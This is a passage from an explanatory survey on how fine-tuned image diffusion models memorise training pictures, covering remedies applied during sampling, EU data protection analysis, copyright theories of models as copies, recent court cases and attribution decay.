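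On 500 memorised prompts for the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average SSCD score fell from 0.51 to 0.16, but caption agreement also fell substantially, from 0.301 to 0.259. On 500 ordinary prompts, caption agreement and FID hardly changed, so wrongly treating a prompt as memorised would do little harm.

The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 500 passes over 2,500 photographs. Their method again balanced copying and caption agreement better than the rival sampling remedies, though they plot this result without giving figures. On Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 of the 500 known prompts scored above 0.30 to begin with, which is too few to establish much about newer models.

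This study suppressed heads while using the training captions, whereas *Finding Dori* looked for different inputs that produce the same picture, so their findings are compatible even though this study's title seems to contradict *Finding Dori*. The selected heads also contain 61 per cent of the neurons that NeMo identifies, and pruning those neurons left the copies recoverable. It is therefore safer to assume that these heads are the usual route from a caption to its copied image than that they are the only place where the model stores the image.

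### Correcting a picture as it forms

The exaggerated estimates that guidance causes also leave a measurable trace. Under guidance, memorised prompts tend to produce unusually large changes from one denoising step to the next. *Broken Memories* uses this to detect copying and correct it during the same run. The method first records the normal size and spread of these changes on 50 ordinary prompts. During sampling, it computes

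score = |size of the change − normal size| / normal spread

When the score exceeds 3, the method rescales the current estimate of the clean image to its normal size. If that estimate is more than 14 standard deviations from normal, the method also keeps the latent and its later changes within their normal ranges until sampling ends. In milder cases it applies the correction only during the first ten steps or so. The correction adds about 0.01 seconds per picture.

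The fine-tuned test used the version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on 200 images, each repeated 200 times. At an SSCD threshold of 0.5, the share of outputs counted as copies fell from 54.5 to 1.5 per cent. Caption agreement fell from 31.5 to 29.9, and FID barely changed. With delayed guidance, 5.5 per cent of outputs were copies and caption agreement was lower, at 28.8, but FID was much better. The paper's headline result of no copies applies to the pretrained model, where caption agreement fell further, from 32.3 to 29.0.

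One rival remedy left every score unchanged, evidently because its detector never triggered on the fine-tuned model. Another, which adjusts the starting noise, reportedly left no copies. But its average SSCD score of 0.394 is identical to its score on the pretrained model, where 35 per cent of outputs were copies, so the entry may be a mistake.

When only part of a picture is copied, correcting the whole picture changes more than necessary. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) locates the copied region and concentrates an existing remedy there, so a copied sofa could change while a new wall colour stays. The map of the region comes from the last two of 50 denoising steps, so a service would have to generate the picture once to find the copy and again to avoid it.

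### When users hold the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce any of these sampling remedies. It can also compare each image with the training images as it is generated and steer it away from close matches, which gave the lowest SSCD scores in most of Yu and colleagues' tests. This requires keeping the training images available and searching them during generation, which may itself be a privacy risk if they are medical scans or family portraits.

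Users of an open model can disable a sampling remedy by changing the code, as Kowalczuk and colleagues point out. FineXtract, the extraction method from the previous section, already replaces the normal guidance formula with its own. A publisher who plans to release a checkpoint should therefore test it with every sampling remedy switched off.

Filtering or retraining changes the file that users download, but if an earlier version is already in circulation, anyone with a copy can still extract the pictures from it.

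## What copying means for privacy and copyright

Sharing a fine-tuned checkpoint may expose patients, artists, people in the training photographs and the uploader. Researchers have shown the risk to people in photographs by experiment. Carlini and colleagues recovered pictures of recognisable people from Stable Diffusion, and Wu and colleagues recovered training images from models that other people had published on Hugging Face. The images in the second test were already public, so it leaked nothing new, but people had made those models for their own purposes.

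The evidence on patients is also experimental. Dutt and colleagues extracted 356 chest X-rays from a fully fine-tuned model. An X-ray carries no name, so identifying the patient would require other information, such as a matching scan from another source. Membership inference can do harm without recovering an image. If a model was trained only on scans of people with one disease, showing that a person's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

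Several artists have sued, so there are real disputes to draw on. The uploader may have to answer to all these people at once, under data protection law and copyright law, and both can apply to a single picture. If a professional photographer took five portraits of a woman, the photographer usually owns the copyright and she holds the data protection rights, so her consent does not replace the photographer's permission.

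### When regulators treat a model as personal data

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about an identifiable person but not anonymous information. If a model contains personal data, whoever shares the model needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Health data needs a further justification.

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators. The EDPB wrote it at the Irish regulator's request. In the EDPB's view, a model is not anonymous simply because it consists of numbers. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even if only software can read it.

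The EDPB treats models differently if they are built to provide personal data about the people in their training data. Such models can never count as anonymous. One of the EDPB's examples is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic that voice.

Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

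- the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The relevant factors include the training data and procedure, how the owner releases the model, what other information an attacker could get, the time and money needed, and the technology available. The owner has to supply the evidence, and regulators decide case by case.

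The test applies to each person, so a low average similarity score is not enough to pass it. If a model trained on photographs of five people copies one of them, the person in that photograph is exposed no matter how low the other four similarity scores are. The EDPB also lists membership inference among the realistic risks, so a model that never copies an image could still fail the test.

This test's weakness is that nobody can say in advance what counts as insignificant. An extraction test that finds no copies cannot rule out a low copying rate, which one regulator might accept for holiday photos and another might reject for medical scans. The answer can also change after a model's release, because a better extraction method adds to the means people are likely to use.

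### A model trained on five portraits

If someone uses DreamBooth to fine-tune a model on five portraits of one woman so that it can draw her in new scenes, the case is very close to the voice example. By the same reasoning, the model is not anonymous, and there is no need to test whether anyone can extract a portrait.

That conclusion holds whether or not the model has memorised the photographs. A checkpoint from the abstraction regime may never reproduce any of the five portraits, but it still generates her face on request. Stopping training early can protect the photographs, including whatever their backgrounds reveal, but it doesn't make the model anonymous.

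The analysis changes if the same five portraits are among 500 pictures used to teach a model a style of lighting. That model is not meant to depict her, so the two likelihoods matter. An attacker who targets a public checkpoint has the weights, can probably find the base model and may be able to guess the captions. FineXtract takes only minutes on a single graphics processor. The uploader would struggle to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to try it, and so would need good evidence that the attack fails. If the attack returns even one of her portraits, the model is not anonymous.

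The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. This would normally cover a family's private use of a model kept on their own computer, but not publication to the whole internet.

A model that contains personal data is not automatically unlawful, since the woman might publish the model herself or agree to its publication. A company that wants to deploy someone else's adapter should check where the pictures came from and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the owner has since made the model truly anonymous.

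Removing copied pictures from the weights might therefore resolve the legal problem with such a model. Pruning would be weak evidence that the pictures were gone, though, because Kowalczuk and colleagues could still recover images afterwards. Their search needs the training image, so a regulator would have to decide whether a stranger could realistically use it to obtain that image.

### Is a model that has memorised a picture a copy of it?

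US copyright law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised a work fits this definition, because its weights are stored on a disk and running the model reproduces the work. Nobody can point to the pixels among the weights, but a JPEG file also holds numbers that mean nothing without a decoder. The model is a copy only of the works it has memorised, not of everything in its training data.

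They also reject a comparison with the video recorder, which copies whatever its user puts in. A model can return a memorised picture because of how its developer trained it, even if no user ever asks for that picture.

Fine-tuning offers some of the best examples for this argument. The vector in which Guo and colleagues store a video clip is effectively a compressed video file. It needs the base model, just as other compressed files need their decoders.

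One objection is that a model may or may not generate a given picture, whereas an ordinary file returns the same content every time. Another is that "reconstruct by any method" could cover too much, because an optimised input can itself supply the picture. A court would have to separate the weights' contribution from the input's. The consequences can also seem disproportionate, since a court might have to order a model worth millions off the market if one memorised photograph makes it an infringing copy. This objection has little force for an adapter trained on five pictures, which costs almost nothing to delete and retrain.

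Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful. They predict that courts will look at how a model functions and will find a copy of a work only where that work is straightforward to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses having represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including one about image models, but had no clients as of July 2026.

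The two views agree about many fine-tuned models. The table applies them to four invented cases.

| What the fine-tuned model does | Has it memorised the picture? | Is extraction straightforward? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the picture on every seed, given its caption | Yes | Yes |
| Returns it once in 1,000 outputs, given its caption | Yes | Doubtful |
| Returns it only to an attack that also uses the base model | Yes | Doubtful |
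| Draws the same subject, and no method recovers the picture | No evidence of it | No |

The second row shows why "straightforward" is hard to define. The chance of seeing the copy rises from about 1 per cent for someone who generates ten pictures to 95 per cent for someone who generates 3,000. Lawyers for the artist and the uploader would each present the figure that helps their client.

A functional test also makes the legal status of a file depend on things outside it. An uploader could make extraction harder by keeping the caption secret, without changing the weights. A researcher who publishes a better attack could then make the same file count as a copy. The test still has some merit, because a picture that only a specialist can recover is unlikely to take sales from the artist, and the law has to draw a line somewhere between a compressed file and an object that plainly isn't a copy.

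Even if a model is a copy, it might not infringe copyright. The uploader may own the pictures or have a licence, and US law allows fair use. Lemley and Cooper cite two California rulings from 2025 that training language models was fair use. In one, the judge stressed that the plaintiffs had given little evidence of harm to their market. Those rulings dealt with the copies that developers made for training, not a copy inside the model.

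An image that is not memorised may still infringe copyright. Copyright does not protect a style as such, but it can protect a character, so a new picture of a famous cartoon fox might infringe even if its SSCD score against every training image is low.

### What courts have decided

Four cases bear on whether a model contains copies. All of them concern models that companies trained on large collections, rather than models that users fine-tuned on a few pictures.

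| Case | Model and works | Does the model contain a copy? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Stable Diffusion; photographs | No | Before the Court of Appeal |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o; nine song lyrics | Yes | On appeal |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | A music generator; six songs | Yes | First-instance ruling |
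| Andersen v Stability AI, California | Image generators; artists' works | Not decided | Key hearing set for September 2027 |

In the English case, Getty had accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty therefore dropped its claims about training and outputs. The remaining question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". According to the law firm Sidley (2025), the judge found that the weights had never contained a copy of Getty's works. She also held that using infringing copies to make something does not make the result an infringing copy.

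That finding is about Getty's photographs. It cannot fully describe Stable Diffusion, since Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred other training images from an early version. An English court would face quite different facts if a fine-tuned model returned its training images on demand.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the issue before. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Since Getty's argument does not depend on memorisation, a win for Stability would not settle the legal position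 of a model that has memorised a picture.

The Munich court reached the opposite result on different evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT returned song lyrics in response to simple prompts. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court accepted a comparison of those outputs with the originals as proof of memorisation. It held that memorisation is a reproduction under German law, because the lyrics are fixed in the model in physical form and people can perceive them indirectly.

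This legal reasoning is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's. But because the prompts were easy, the case would probably come out the same way under the functional test, so it does not help to choose between the two approaches. A case about a picture that only FineXtract can recover would be more useful for that purpose.

Two other holdings in LG München I (2025) could matter to someone who fine-tunes a model. The court held that the German exception for text and data mining covers copying to assemble training material but not the training itself. It also held OpenAI responsible for the infringing outputs. Responsibility can pass to a user who provokes a copy, but not when the prompt is simple. Someone who uploads an adapter that reproduces a painting in response to its rare word would therefore struggle to shift responsibility to the user.

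The same chamber decided the case against Suno, whose model generates music. PPC Land reports that the court ordered the company to stop storing the six works "as parameters or other data structures" inside the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. The court also applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* again ties the result to outputs from relatively simple prompts. According to Reed Smith (2026), as of August 2026 this ruling was not final and the OpenAI case was pending before the Munich appeal court.

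The US case closest to fine-tuned image models is the artists' suit against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed the claim that the model itself was an infringing derivative work, meaning an unauthorised adaptation of the works it trained on. The case continued, but Lemley and Cooper note that US courts have yet to address whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. The court will not address this soon in the artists' case, because on 28 September 2026 the judge moved the hearing on summary judgment, where a court can decide claims without a trial, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

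### Attribution decay

An artist may also want to show that a particular output depends on a particular painting. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published evidence that this is often impossible for models trained on large collections. The larger the training set, the less any one item affects a given output, an effect they call attribution decay.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) describes a method that avoids retraining a model for every item. It trains a group of models on different, overlapping parts of the data and generates pictures with the whole group. To remove an artist, it drops every model that trained on that artist's work and generates the picture again. If four out of eight models had seen the artist, the other four would produce the new version. This reduced group is smaller than one retrained from scratch without the artist, so it only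 approximates the model that would have existed.

Researchers trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, then regenerated a picture with each artist's work left out in turn. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, quotes Dai as saying that with large datasets no single piece of data significantly alters the image. Yavuz explains that this could lead to a legal argument that an output does not infringe a work if removing that work from the training data leaves the output unchanged. Dai finds it ironic that, on this reasoning, a developer who takes more works produces outputs that infringe less.

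Removal tests can miss copying when the training set contains near-duplicates, because they measure whether an output depends on one source, not whether it reproduces that source. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted had many near-duplicates in the training set. Removing one of those files would leave the others, and the model would probably still return the picture. No single file would appear to matter, even though the output would be a near-exact copy.

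Removing several related images can also have a clear effect. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) removed the most influential images for a given CIFAR-10 output, retrained the model and used the same seed again, which produced a substantially different picture. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) compared removing a whole style with removing the same number of images at random. Removing the style changed the model's noise predictions for that style more than random removal did. This suggests that a style can have a measurable effect on the model even when no single picture does. The result is consistent with Dai and Gifford, since a change in the predictions need not alter the finished picture much.

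With a handful of training images, the reason for attribution decay largely disappears. Early in sampling, the optimal estimate is close to an average of the training images. If x̄ is the equal average of n images, removing image x_j moves it by

(x̄ − x_j) / (n − 1)

Removing one image from a training set moves the set's average by one ten-thousandth of the distance between the average and that image if the set has 10,001 images, and by a quarter of that distance if it has five. Late in sampling, the model's estimate settles on the nearest training image, so removing that image takes away the picture the model would have copied. If the training set has only one image, removing it leaves only the base model.

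Fine-tuning also makes the removal test quick. At the speed of Wu and colleagues' DreamBooth runs, an owner could train five more models, each leaving out a different one of the five photographs, in under an hour and a half. Every run should use the same starting weights and random numbers, because two runs on identical data can otherwise differ.

An artist who finds an adapter online cannot repeat its training, but can run the same prompts through the base model, which has not been fine-tuned on the adapter's training pictures. If the adapter reproduces a painting on many seeds and the base model never does, fine-tuning is almost certainly responsible. The artist still cannot tell from this comparison which file the uploader used.
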